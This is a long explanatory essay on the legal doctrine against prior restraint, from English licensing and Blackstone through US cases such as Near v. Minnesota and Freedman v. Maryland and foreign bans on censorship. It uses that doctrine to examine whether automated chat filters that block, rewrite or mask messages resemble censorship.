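# Real-time AI intervention in speech and the legal case against prior restraint

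## What prior restraint is, and where the rule against it came from

A prior restraint is an official measure that stops speech before anyone can read or hear it, such as a licence requirement or a court order. Many legal systems treat it with more suspicion than a penalty that follows publication. Software can now do something that looks similar to everyday messages. Suppose a tenant types this into a neighbourhood chat:

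"The damned building inspector took a bribe from my landlord."

Real-time intervention is software acting on those words after the tenant produces them and before the neighbours receive them. It comes in five kinds. They differ in what the neighbours end up seeing and in whether the tenant has an override, meaning a way to send the original words despite the software. Products vary, but the usual pattern is this:

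| Kind | What happens to the sentence | Override? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The message does not go out, and the neighbours see nothing. | No |
| Rewriting | The neighbours receive "I have a concern about the building inspector." | No |
| Masking | The neighbours receive "The ###### building inspector took a bribe from my landlord." | No |
| Prompting | A notice asks whether the tenant really wants to send this. | Yes, by pressing send again |
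| Suggesting | After "The damned building inspector", the software offers "came by today". | Yes, by typing on |

Tools that suggest words work by predicting what comes next. The other four usually pick out the sentences to act on with a classifier, a program that sorts text, sound or images into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Developers commonly build one from many examples that people have labelled. The program learns which features go with each label and gives each new sentence a score, and the operator chooses the score above which the tool acts. The score reflects how closely a sentence resembles past examples, so it can't show whether a claim, such as that the inspector took the money, is true.

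A classifier can wrongly mark permitted speech as forbidden (a false positive) or let forbidden speech through (a miss). Moving its cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When forbidden speech is rare, false positives can also outnumber correct detections. If a thousand of a million messages break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly marks 1% of the rest, it stops 950 offending messages and 9,990 innocent ones. More than nine in ten of the messages it stops are therefore permitted.

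### A rule about method

In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), Yale law professor Thomas Emerson contrasted prior restraint with subsequent punishment, a penalty such as a fine, damages or prison imposed after publication. He stressed that the American rule "deals with limitations of form rather than of substance". A government that can punish a newspaper for printing obscenity may still have no power to screen the paper's copy beforehand.

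If the tenant's accusation is false, the inspector can sue for defamation and perhaps win damages, and the rule against prior restraint is no defence. The rule forbids an official from requiring approval before the message goes out, and a judge from banning it in advance.

Fear of a penalty also stops speech, so the line between prior restraint and later punishment is not entirely clear. A tenant who expects a lawsuit may delete the sentence even if it is true, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Emerson conceded this at the outset but thought the two methods could still affect free expression quite differently. Later critics have disputed his view.

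### English licensing and Blackstone's formula

The rule began as a reaction to licensing, a system in which nobody may publish without an official's advance approval. The English version reached its fullest statutory form in 1662 with Parliament's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*. A printer had to enter each book in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, and then get a licence. Senior judges reviewed law books, the secretaries of state reviewed history and politics, the heralds reviewed books on coats of arms, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London reviewed nearly everything else. The licenser certified that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners, and the printer had to reproduce the certificate at the front. The licenser also kept a copy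 to prevent changes after approval. The Act limited the number of master printers to twenty, not counting those of the king and the universities.

Charles II's government could already ban particular works or impose punishment after publication. According to *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008), the government also wanted to control content before publication. The Licensing Act was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695.

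The best-known attack on licensing, Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), is older than the Act. It urged the Long Parliament to withdraw a licensing order issued in June 1643. Much of Milton's case concerns how licensing affects a writer's work. An author who thinks of an improvement while the book is at the press must go back to the licenser, perhaps a dozen times, or publish a worse book. The licenser may "blot or alter" whatever does not suit him, which amounts to masking and rewriting by hand. Readers then have reason to doubt that the author speaks with any authority. Milton also argued that anyone learned enough to judge books would hate to spend his days reading manuscripts he had not chosen, so the job would fall to the ignorant or the corrupt.

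Milton did not object to punishment after publication. He approved of an earlier order that only required printers to register their names, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for published books that proved libellous. The toleration he asked for did not extend to Catholicism.

Licensing ended half a century later, for reasons that had little to do with principle. In 1695 the Commons left the Act out of a bill to renew expiring laws, and the Lords put it back. On 17 April the Commons adopted eighteen reasons for refusing to renew the Act, and the Lords gave way the next day. Most of the reasons were about trade. Members complained that the Stationers monopolised the classics and sold bad editions at extravagant prices, and that imported books might rot at the docks while awaiting inspection. Customs officers could not lawfully open a packet of books until the inspectors arrived,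 but they had to open a packet to find out whether it held books. The members also objected to the house searches.

The historian Thomas Macaulay, whom Emerson quotes, found "not a word" in the list on whether unlicensed printing was a good thing. He was nearly right, though the fifteenth reason comes close to addressing that question. It is that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them, and the example given is how books against popery would have fared had the Catholic James II kept his throne. The people in charge can interpret an undefined standard however they want, and that complaint applies to any censor.

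John Locke, who influenced the Commons through his friend Edward Clarke, a member of parliament, did write about the principle. In a passage in Free Speech History's *1695*, Locke saw no reason why a man should not print whatever he might speak and answer for it afterwards, and he called the alternative "gagging a man". But Deazley finds that Locke directed most of his anger at the Stationers. Historians still differ over the cause of the lapse, but neither of the two explanations cited by the historian Hannah Barker makes it a victory for free speech. One of her colleagues attributes it to a government busy with other matters, and another blames the inefficiency of the system.

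The authorities continued to prosecute seditious libel, a crime that covered much criticism of the government. The Commons had argued in the first of its eighteen reasons that the common law could punish seditious authors without a licensing act. Emerson writes that the authorities used the libel law more often and more severely after licensing ended. Daniel Defoe was an early target for a 1702 pamphlet, the example given in the Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005).

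William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* became the most influential summary of English law, made this state of affairs the definition of press freedom. Liberty of the press, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". Bird (2016), in *Liberties of Press and Speech*, dates the definition to 1769. Blackstone argued that a licenser makes one man the judge of every disputed point in learning, religion and government, whereas a trial punishes only the abuse of a freedom the writer has already exercised. In a criminal prosecution for libel, truth was no defense, and the court could order corporal punishment as well as a fine. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints the passage in *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* and cautions that Americans of the early republic disputed whether it described English law correctly.

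In 1798 Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to publish false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, recounts how a congressional committee defended that law with Blackstone's distinction between restraint before publication and punishment after it. The committee argued that the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, ruled out only previous restraints. James Madison, who had drafted the amendment, called such reasoning a "mockery". The Supreme Court did not settle until the twentieth century that the amendment limits punishment too.

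### Near v. Minnesota

The US Supreme Court first used the doctrine to strike down a statute in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The case concerned the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that Jay Near and Howard Guilford launched in September 1927. Its articles alleged that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in the city while the authorities looked away, and they accused the police chief, Frank Brunskill, of graft. They were also crudely antisemitic. Gunmen shot and wounded Guilford after the first issue. Brunskill stopped vendors from selling the paper, according to the Free Speech Center's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*. After nine issues the county attorney, Floyd Olson, whom the paper had also attacked, went to court to close it.

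He relied on a 1925 state law that made it a public nuisance to be in the business of regularly publishing a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper or other periodical. A judge could stop the publisher permanently with an injunction, a court order forbidding an act. Disobeying it was contempt of court and could bring a fine of $1,000 or a year in jail. The state did not have to prove the articles false. To defend himself, the publisher had to show that they were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

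The trial court first barred all future editions of the paper while the case went on. Near offered no evidence at trial, and the judge then permanently forbade the defendants to publish any "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper, as defined by law". Minnesota's highest court upheld the order, saying it did not prevent them from running a newspaper "in harmony with the public welfare". While the case was before the U.S. Supreme Court, the state legislature considered repealing the law. Floyd Olson, now the governor, was among those urging repeal, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota*. The state house voted for repeal, but the senate blocked it.

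The Supreme Court ruled for Near by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes judged the statute by its practical effect, not its form. A publisher under such an injunction who wanted to accuse officials again would have to satisfy a judge about the new article or risk jail, and this, Hughes wrote, "is of the essence of censorship". Officials with a grievance could sue for libel. The statute allowed truth as a defence, but Hughes held that this did not make it constitutional. If a legislature could make publishers prove truth and good motives to a judge, he reasoned, it could also make them prove both to an administrator before printing, which would be a short step from full censorship.

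Hughes accepted that the immunity had limits, but "only in exceptional cases". A government could prevent obstruction of military recruiting, or the publication of troop positions and the sailing dates of troop ships. It could also act against obscenity and against incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. He left open whether courts could issue injunctions to protect private rights. The opinion barely explains these exceptions. Later decisions described the general rule as a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint, but Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* concludes that no cohesive account of the exceptions has emerged.

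Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread the history. He argued that Blackstone's "previous restraint" meant licensing by an official who read everything before publication, whereas Minnesota required no one to submit anything. Near had published nine issues freely, a court had found them to be a nuisance after a trial, and the injunction only barred him from repeating the offense. Butler added that libel suits were too weak a remedy against publishers who used scandal for blackmail.

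Emerson admits that Butler had a good case on form, because on paper the Minnesota law was a system of subsequent punishment through contempt. He answers by pointing to the order's practical effect on a publisher. One judge could send the publisher to prison without a jury for breaking a command whose key words, "scandalous" and "defamatory", had no firm meaning. A publisher facing that risk would show doubtful articles to the judge first, and the judge would become a censor without intending to. This argument depends heavily on the order's vagueness, and it would have much less force against an injunction that banned one specific sentence a court had already found false.

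### Where private software falls

In Near, the Supreme Court protected liberty from "invasion by state action", meaning conduct attributable to government. Most constitutional speech guarantees restrict only state action. The First Amendment names Congress, and the Fourteenth, on which Near won, binds the states. Neither applies to an editor who turns down a letter or, ordinarily, to a company whose chat program deletes the tenant's sentence, although courts sometimes treat a private company's conduct as the government's own.

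The doctrine developed in response to restraints imposed by bishops, secretaries of state and a county judge, all of whom held public power. Even the Stationers' Company, a private guild, got its authority over the press from the Crown and Parliament. Judges therefore did not need to say whether prior restraint is wrong because it stops speech or because the state is the one stopping it.

A chat filter screens every message before the audience sees it, including messages from people whom nobody has accused of anything. In this respect it is closer to the licenser of 1662 than to the judge in Minneapolis, who dealt with one publisher, after nine issues and a hearing. But the constitutional rule does not apply where a company runs the filter for its own purposes. An objection to such a filter has to draw on the reasons behind the rule, and on how far they hold when the censor is a private firm.

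## Why stopping speech is held to be worse than punishing it

In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), a case about a city that chose who could use its public auditorium, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a free society would rather punish "the few who abuse rights of speech" than "throttle them and all others beforehand". Mayton quotes the sentence to attack it. In that sentence, the Court only partly explains the preference, by noting that advance control falls on everyone. Emerson had given a much fuller account twenty years earlier, listing eight considerations.

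Emerson's list describes licensing by a government official. He thought many of the same points applied to court orders, though often with less force. Seven of the eight points count against prior restraint. The other, certainty, is a common argument in its favour, which Emerson included to answer it.

### Emerson's eight considerations

Emerson's first argument was that prior restraint reaches more speech than punishment does. A prosecutor deals with the few publications that somebody complains about, while a licenser deals with all of them, including the innocent and the routine. If a town required approval for every message in the tenant's neighbourhood chat, an official would read notices about lost cats as well as the accusation against the building inspector, and could wrongly refuse any of them.

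Timing is another reason. Punishment comes after the words have reached their readers, whereas a ban in advance keeps them from ever arriving, and even a temporary hold can leave them stale. In June 1971 the federal government obtained a temporary order that stopped the *New York Times* from continuing to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American involvement in Vietnam. James Oakes, one of the appeal judges, recalls in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982) that his court had seventy-two hours to deal with a record of forty-seven volumes and 7,000 pages. The newspaper won six to three in the Supreme Court, but by then it had been unable to print the documents for about two weeks.

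Refusing permission is also easier than prosecuting. A prosecution takes time, money and staff, and an official may hesitate to put a citizen through it. A licenser needs only "a simple stroke of the pen", and then the citizen has to act. An official who would never take the tenant to court over the word "damned" might strike it out of a draft. Emerson concluded that officials would suppress more speech in advance than they would punish afterwards, even on identical facts.

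Licensing also gives speakers weaker procedural protection than prosecution does. A criminal defendant has the presumption of innocence, strict rules of evidence and usually a jury. A single official decides a licence application, and courts reviewing the decision tend to defer to it. Emerson thought juries still gave some protection, and he cited the failed cases that prosecutors in two New Jersey cities brought against theatre managers for showing the film *The Moon Is Blue*.

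Trials are public, whereas a licenser can refuse permission in a letter that nobody else reads. Outsiders then can't tell why the licenser refused or whether similar works are treated alike. Emerson noted that people who wanted certain paperbacks banned were reluctant to bring the censorship into the open. He conceded that secrecy has some advantages, since an obscenity trial advertises the book and some authors would rather avoid the attention.

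Emerson thought the censor's own incentives were perhaps the most important consideration. "The function of the censor is to censor," he wrote, and a censor who finds nothing to suppress has little to show for the job. People who want something banned also write in more often than people who would have enjoyed it. Emerson admitted that nobody seemed to have studied the psychology of censors properly, so he relied on common experience. The evidence is still largely anecdotal. Mayton describes a police sergeant whose standard was "nothing pink or red" and a Memphis film censor who banned scenes of train robberies, apparently because robbers had held up his train when he was young.

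One argument for licensing is that it gives publishers certainty. They can find out what the authorities will allow without risking prison, and some prefer licensing for that reason. Emerson added that the same wish for safety helped to produce private censorship in the film and comic-book industries. He replied that protecting publishers in this way harms society, because less gets published, people who would have taken the risk lose the chance, and everyone gets used to asking permission first.

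A licence did not always protect its holder, either. *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* (Meyerson, 2001) describes the 1637 trial of William Prynne for seditious libel. Prynne had a licence for his religious tracts, though he may not have obtained it properly. The trial caused comment because the Star Chamber, the royal court that policed printing, usually acted only against unlicensed books.

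Finally, prior restraint is easier to enforce. A prosecutor in a libel case has to show what is wrong with the words, but one enforcing a licensing law only has to show that there was no licence. In 1526 an English church court summoned the printer Thomas Berthelet for publishing a bishop's sermon in favour of burning heretical books. Although the content was acceptable to the Church, Meyerson explains, Berthelet's offence was to print it before the bishop had looked it over. Emerson added that disobedience is an insult to the licenser, who then has a personal reason to pursue it.

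Emerson defended a general rule against prior restraint because judges would struggle to compare it with later punishment in every case, and because he expected licensing to do more damage in a fairly open society. He did not claim that prior restraint is always worse. A repressive state that imposes severe criminal sentences can silence more people than a lenient licensing system does.

### The same considerations applied to software

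Emerson had human officials in mind. Much of his reasoning does not depend on them.

| Consideration | Does it depend on a human official? |
|---|---|
| Breadth | No. Software can check every message at very little cost, which no staff of readers could do. |
| Timing and delay | Only partly. An automatic check usually takes a moment, so the delay nearly disappears. A blocked message still never arrives, and an appeal still takes time. |
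| Tendency to decide against speech | No. Once the tool is running, stopping one more message costs its operator almost nothing. The operator can reduce the tendency by raising the cut-off score. |
| Procedure | No. A classifier produces its score without a hearing. The operator may offer one later. |
| Public scrutiny | No. Software can keep a complete record of what it stops, but outsiders benefit only if the operator publishes it. |
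| The censor's incentives | Yes. A program has no career and no prejudices about train robberies, although it can reproduce the prejudices of the people who labelled its examples. |
| Certainty and risk | No. The speaker learns at once whether a message has passed, if the tool gives notice. But a message that passes can still be defamatory. |
| Effectiveness | Mostly no. A tool that blocks needs no prosecutor to enforce its result. Only the licenser's injured pride disappears. |

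The row on incentives is less reassuring than it looks, because somebody still chooses the cut-off. A company that runs a chat service will hear about abusive messages that get through, but it may not hear about innocent ones that are blocked, especially if neither the sender nor the recipient knows. Emerson saw a similar imbalance in the complaints a censor receives. Unlike a government licenser, however, a company can lose customers if its filter irritates them. Which pressure is stronger will vary between products, so the fact that the censor is now a machine does not settle the matter.

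### Chilling, freezing and the duty to obey

An injunction is quite different from the licensing Emerson described. It names particular people, and a judge usually hears both sides before making it permanent. The Supreme Court nevertheless applied the same rule to injunctions in *Near v. Minnesota*, and later scholars have tried to explain why.

Law professor Vincent Blasi offered an explanation in a 1981 article, *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint*. In Oakes's summary, Blasi argues that licensing and injunctions both rest on the premise that speech is an unusually dangerous force which the state has to regulate. Blasi finds that premise incompatible with individual autonomy and limited government, and Oakes agrees. Blasi describes the attitude behind both devices well, but that attitude does not by itself distinguish them from criminal law, since a legislature that makes a whole category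 of speech a crime also seems to regard speech as dangerous.

A more familiar explanation is that prior restraint affects the speaker more severely. Alexander Bickel, the law professor who argued the *New York Times*'s side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1975 that "a criminal statute chills, prior restraint freezes". A person who fears punishment can still decide to speak, whereas a prior restraint is meant to take that decision away.

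The Supreme Court adopted the contrast a year later in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, adding that the freeze may be only temporary. A Nebraska judge had barred the press, until a jury was in place, from reporting a murder suspect's confession and other facts strongly pointing to guilt. The Court overturned the order. Wells (2000), in *Bringing Structure to the Law of Injunctions Against Expression*, quotes the Court's description of prior restraints as the "most serious and least tolerable infringement on First Amendment rights".

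The judge had a serious purpose, which was to protect a fair trial. But a court considering such an order now has to ask how much publicity there is, whether other measures would protect the trial, and whether the order would work. The crimes in this case took place in a community of 850 people, where much of the information had already spread by word of mouth. The North Carolina media-law guide *Can a judge order you not to publish what you saw* concludes that a judge can almost never satisfy the test.

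An injunction differs from a criminal law because of what American lawyers call the collateral bar rule. A newspaper can defy either one and accept the penalty, which is an obvious objection to Bickel's contrast. But under this rule, someone who disobeys an injunction usually can't argue in their defence that it was unconstitutional, whereas someone who breaks a criminal statute can argue this about the statute at trial and will go free if the court agrees. A person under an injunction is expected to ask a court to lift it and to stay silent in the meantime.

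Two cases from Birmingham, Alabama, show that people who defy an injunction can lose the right to challenge it, while people charged with breaking a law can still challenge the law. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers who had led civil rights marches in defiance of an injunction. Because they had not first asked a court to dissolve the injunction, they could not contest it after the march. The city also prosecuted one of the ministers, Fred Shuttlesworth, for marching without a permit. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed that conviction, agreeing that the permit law had been unconstitutional as written.

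The rule has exceptions, such as when the court had no jurisdiction or the order was transparently invalid, but few speakers would want to risk their liberty by relying on one. Wells groups the rule with the contempt power and temporary orders as features that might still justify special hostility to injunctions. This seems to support the freezing metaphor better than the idea that a court order is more frightening than a criminal statute.

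### What a lawful censor has to do

American law never banned all advance screening of speech. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago rule requiring exhibitors to submit films to the city before showing them, though it decided only that such a requirement was not always unconstitutional. The Court set conditions for such requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film except newsreels to a State Board of Censors. Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state agreed that nothing was wrong with the film and that he would have received a licence if he had asked, but convicted him anyway. His case resembles Berthelet's, more than four centuries earlier.

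Unlike the Birmingham marchers who had defied an injunction, Freedman could challenge the scheme he had disobeyed. The Court reversed his conviction and held that a state may require films in advance only if the procedure meets three conditions:

1. The censor must prove that the film falls outside constitutional protection. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it falls inside.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court's ruling may only keep things as they are, for as short a time as possible.
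3. The procedure must ensure a prompt final decision by a judge.

Maryland's system failed all three. After a refusal, the exhibitor had to start the court case and persuade the judge, and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported appeal with dates, the first court decision took four months and the exhibitor's final victory took six. The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a better model, with a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing. Meyerson notes that as early as 1546, a proclamation of Henry VIII gave licensers two days to decide on each book.

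One reason for the conditions was the cost of a lawsuit. Showing one film in one city may not be worth that cost to the theatre, or to the distributor, which can show the film nearly everywhere else. A censor's mistake can therefore stand because correcting it costs too much. Freedman did fight, and his case took two years to reach the Supreme Court, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland*. The problem would be far worse for a chat message, which is worth less than a film to almost everyone and may be useless within hours.

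The justices also had some evidence that the censors made mistakes. A footnote citing Emerson records that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. There were only three such cases, all brought by companies that thought they could win, so they are weak evidence of how often the board was wrong overall. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black would have forbidden film censorship however fast the procedure was.

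State censorship of films did not last long under the *Freedman* conditions. The encyclopedia entry *Prior Restraint and Censorship* calls it "virtually dead" and credits both the courts' procedural demands and the film industry's voluntary rating system, a private arrangement that took over part of the censors' work. The Constitution does not impose these conditions on private companies, but they are a useful standard for comparison. A typical chat filter decides quickly but leaves the sender to contest the decision.

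### Which restraints count

Emerson used the term "prior restraint" broadly. He included licences, injunctions, and laws that make speech conditional on steps such as registering as a lobbyist or paying a newspaper tax. He also saw elements of prior restraint in tests of political opinion for certain jobs. The modern Court defines prior restraint more narrowly.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Alexander v. United States* (1993) concerned Ferris Alexander, who owned more than a dozen shops and theatres that dealt in sexually explicit material. A jury found that four magazines and three videotapes sold there were obscene, and convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offences. The trial judge sentenced him to prison, fined him and ordered him to forfeit assets connected with the business. Alexander objected that the government was closing down a bookseller over seven items, and so preventing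 him from selling lawful books and films in future.

Five justices held that the forfeiture order was not a prior restraint, and three dissented in full. Wells quotes a definition of prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders "forbidding certain communications when issued in advance of the time" they are to occur. The forfeiture order did not forbid any communication. Alexander could open another shop the next day if he found the money, so the majority treated his loss as punishment for past crimes.

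This is hard to reconcile with the Court's approach in *Near*, which looked at the practical effect of Minnesota's law rather than its form. Under *Alexander*, a measure can put a bookseller out of business and still not be a prior restraint. The wording of the definition also matters for software, because a filter doesn't order anyone to do anything. A law or court order requiring a company to install a filter would come closer to the definition than the filter itself.

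### The critics

Prior restraint may not be a good category if it can include an order against one newspaper but exclude the loss of a chain of bookshops. John Jeffries reached that conclusion in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983). In a passage that Meyerson quotes, he argued that the doctrine had become "so far removed from its historic function" and so unevenly applied that it no longer deserved separate treatment. It had begun as a rule against licensing, but Jeffries observed that many people now understood it chiefly as a rule against injunctions, and the Court had never properly explained why injunctions should be presumed unconstitutional.

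The Court's decisions support him. Wells lists injunctions and similar orders that the Court upheld without much difficulty. In 1941 it allowed an injunction against picketing near a dairy. In 1973 it allowed an order that stopped a Pittsburgh newspaper from sorting certain job advertisements into columns by sex, and in 1984 one that kept a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through a lawsuit. In 1994 it said that some injunctions affecting speech are not prior restraints. Lawyers have learned to exploit the confusion. The First Amendment lawyer Floyd Abrams admitted that he was tempted to call anything that even vaguely resembled a prior restraint by that name.

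Meyerson replies that the doctrine needs a better definition. He argues that a legal system that allows punishment for some speech needs procedures to protect lawful speech near the boundary, because biased or overeager officials will otherwise expand what counts as unlawful. He looks for the definition in the separation of powers, which limits when each branch of government may act against speech. This may help with legislatures and judges, but it helps less with a private company, where the same managers can write the rule, run the filter and hear the appeal.

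The Pittsburgh newspaper case offers a better answer to Jeffries. Oakes quotes Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote there that the "special vice" of a prior restraint is that it suppresses speech before anyone has adequately determined that the Constitution does not protect it. This explains why a licence requirement and a hasty temporary injunction are grouped together, and why an order issued after a full trial is much less objectionable. By then a court has made a finding, for which a classifier's score is a very poor substitute.

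Scordato (1989) argues in *Distinction Without a Difference* that the usual definition of prior restraint doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the term. Restraining speech beforehand should mean preventing it, as when the government physically seizes a speaker's means of expression. A licensing law or an injunction normally leaves the speaker able to publish but threatens a penalty for doing so, as a criminal statute does. Scordato would therefore limit the doctrine to literal restraints and have courts assess licences and injunctions by more direct tests.

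The collateral bar rule partly answers Scordato, since it gives an injunction a force that a statute lacks, but he has a point about the language. The Court's definition in *Alexander* requires an order that forbids communication, whereas his depends on whether the state has physically stopped it. Blocking software run by a government would fit his definition better than any court order, because the speaker could not choose to disobey.

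Mayton's argument is the most troubling for people who support the doctrine because they care about speech. He agrees that licensing is bad and that licensers have vague powers and a narrow outlook, but he says injunctions have neither fault to the same degree. Someone has to consider a publication worth the expense of a lawsuit, and the state has to give its reasons in open court. One speaker then learns from the order where the legal line is. A criminal law, by contrast, threatens everyone it might cover, including people who would win at trial but don't want to risk one. Mayton argues that by discouraging injunctions, the Court encourages governments to use criminal laws, which silence more people.

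If a criminal libel law led 100 of 10,000 writers to abandon an article each, the public would lose 100 articles. An injunction against a single newspaper might block only one. Scordato similarly argues that a weak threat to everybody may do more harm overall than a strong threat to one person.

Meyerson answers that the comparison can't be resolved because nobody knows the real numbers. If the law deters one writer in a hundred thousand, the result reverses. He would rather oppose both kinds of restriction, but if he had to choose, he would keep the doctrine with the long history. His criticism is fair to anyone who claims to have calculated the answer, but it doesn't show that Mayton is wrong. The Pentagon Papers case raises a more specific problem for Mayton. The order that stopped the *New York Times* took effect before the courts had finished deciding whether the government was entitled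 to it, so the careful hearing that Mayton values came after the paper had already been stopped from publishing.

Even if Mayton is right about injunctions, his argument does little to support chat filters. He defends injunctions because they are narrow and come with a hearing. A filter is as broad as a criminal law, since it applies to everyone who uses the service, and it can block a message without a hearing.

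### Measuring what nobody said

Courts have made little progress in measuring chilling effects. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds that the Supreme Court has no consistent test for deciding when a chilling effect makes a law unconstitutional or when it allows someone to sue. Its database search found 839 Supreme Court cases that mention both speech and the First Amendment, 110 of which also contain the word "chill".

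The Supreme Court's rulings on deterred speech are difficult to reconcile. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists said they were avoiding confidential conversations because the government might be listening. The Court held that they could not sue because they could not show that anyone had intercepted their calls or was likely to. Two years earlier, the Court had struck down an Arizona system of public campaign funding, reasoning that it would discourage privately funded candidates and their supporters from spending money. The Court did not require proof that anyone had spent less.

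The article attributes much of this to the fact that there is no way to measure speech that did not happen. It proposes a three-step test. The people suing would first have to show that the law has chilled their own speech or is likely to, and then that it would chill a reasonable person's speech. The government could then win only by showing that the law doesn't have this effect, or that it is sufficiently tailored to an adequate public interest.

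If courts adopted the test, laws that threaten later punishment would be easier to challenge, and the special treatment of prior restraint would matter less. But the test relies on a judgment about what a reasonable person would do, and it doesn't measure how much speech those laws deter. Courts therefore couldn't use it to determine whether the "freeze" Bickel attributed to prior restraint is worse than the "chill" he attributed to the threat of punishment.

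A software filter can record every message it blocks, so its operator can count those messages and check how many were permissible. But nobody can count the messages that users never typed because they knew about the filter. *Chill* points out that people may hold back because they believe someone is watching, even when they face no penalty. A filter that blocks very little could therefore still deter a lot of speech that its logs would not record.

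### Questions for the cases

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any law or tool that acts on a person's words before they reach an audience:

- Who decides? It may be an official, a judge, or a company that has chosen a classifier and its cut-off score. It also matters what the decision-maker stands to lose from a wrong refusal, compared with a wrong approval.
- What is screened? Some systems check everything that everyone writes, while others deal only with words that somebody has complained about.
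- Does the speaker know? A writer who sees a refusal can reword the message, complain or use another service. A writer who sees nothing will probably assume that the message arrived.
- Is there an override or an appeal? An override lets the speaker publish and take the consequences, as a system of subsequent punishment does. An appeal is useful only if it succeeds while the words still matter.
- Does the audience ever get the words? If readers receive them late, in part or in someone else's version, they may not realise that anything is missing.

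## Bans on advance censorship outside the United States

The First Amendment does not mention censorship or prior restraint, so American judges had to develop their rule case by case. Some other constitutions and treaties explicitly ban advance censorship. These bans reflect the same suspicion of censorship as the American rule, but they do not all define it the same way. Whether a chat filter could ever violate one of them depends mostly on the definition.

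### The American Convention and a film about Christ

The broadest ban is in Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty in force across much of Latin America that the United States signed but never ratified. Under Article 13, freedom of expression "shall not be subject to prior censorship". A state may hold people liable afterwards, but only if the liability is expressly set out in law and is necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. None of these aims can justify a ban in advance. Blackstone also rejected restraints before publication and accepted punishment afterwards, though he did not limit the punishment in these ways.

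The article's one exception allows a law to subject "public entertainments" to prior censorship solely to protect children and adolescents. A film board can therefore set an age limit of eighteen, but it can't ban a film for adults.

Chile's 1980 constitution provided for film censorship, which a council within the education ministry carried out. In 1988 the council refused to let cinemas show Martin Scorsese's *The Last Temptation of Christ*. The distributor asked again, and in November 1996 the council approved the film for adults only, a restriction the exception permits. Seven people then went to court on behalf of Jesus Christ, the Catholic Church and themselves. The Court of Appeal in Santiago cancelled the approval, reasoning that the film deformed the image of Christ and that a right to describe reality does not include a right to reinvent it. Chile's Supreme Court upheld the decision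 in June 1997.

Six Chileans who objected to the ban, none of whom had made the film, eventually won before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Case of “The Last Temptation of Christ” (Olmedo-Bustos et al.) v. Chile* (2001). The court held that the public's right to receive ideas matters as much as a speaker's right to express them, and that any preventive measure impairs freedom of expression, apart from the exception for children.

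Chile's government hardly defended the ban. The president had proposed a constitutional amendment to end film censorship, and the lower house had passed it by 86 votes to none. The government argued instead that a state is not responsible for a court decision its executive does not endorse. The judges disagreed, so a court decision can also count as censorship under the American Convention. Reuters, in *Chile at Odds Over 'Last Temptation of Christ'*, later reported that the film was still prohibited because the law scrapping the ban had not come into force.

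Article 13 is stricter than American law. It seems to leave no room for the advance review of films for adults that *Freedman* allowed, however fast the procedure. It also lacks the exception in *Near* for the sailing dates of troop ships. Read literally, the treaty would make the government wait for publication and then prosecute. The Chilean case didn't test how far judges would follow the text in an emergency, since nobody suggested the film put lives at risk.

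### Germany and Japan: absolute but narrow

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, bans censorship without exceptions. It allows general laws and laws protecting young people or personal honour to limit speech, but not through censorship. For example, parliament can make it a crime to call publicly for violence, but it can't require authors to submit their manuscripts so that officials can check them for such calls.

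Under the prevailing reading of the ban, "censorship" means only a duty to submit a work to a state agency for approval before anyone produces or distributes it (Heldt, *Upload-Filters*, 2019). The ban therefore doesn't cover an order to remove a published article. Such an order may still violate freedom of expression, but a court would have to weigh the reasons for it.

According to a Heidelberg University summary, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court justified the ban in 1972 by reasoning that the mere existence of a procedure for censoring works in advance paralyses intellectual life. This objection would apply even to a board that approved every manuscript. It also applies fairly well to a chat filter, but only if users know that the filter scans their messages.

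Japan's constitution likewise provides that "no censorship shall be maintained". Japan's Supreme Court issued the leading ruling on this ban in December 1984, after customs officers in Sapporo stopped an importer's sexually explicit films and books. The court held that the ban has no exceptions, even for the public welfare. But it defined censorship as an administrative body's general examination of works before publication to prohibit those it considers improper. The customs check fell outside this definition, partly because the works had already been published abroad, the officers examined them while collecting duties, and the importer could challenge the decision in court.

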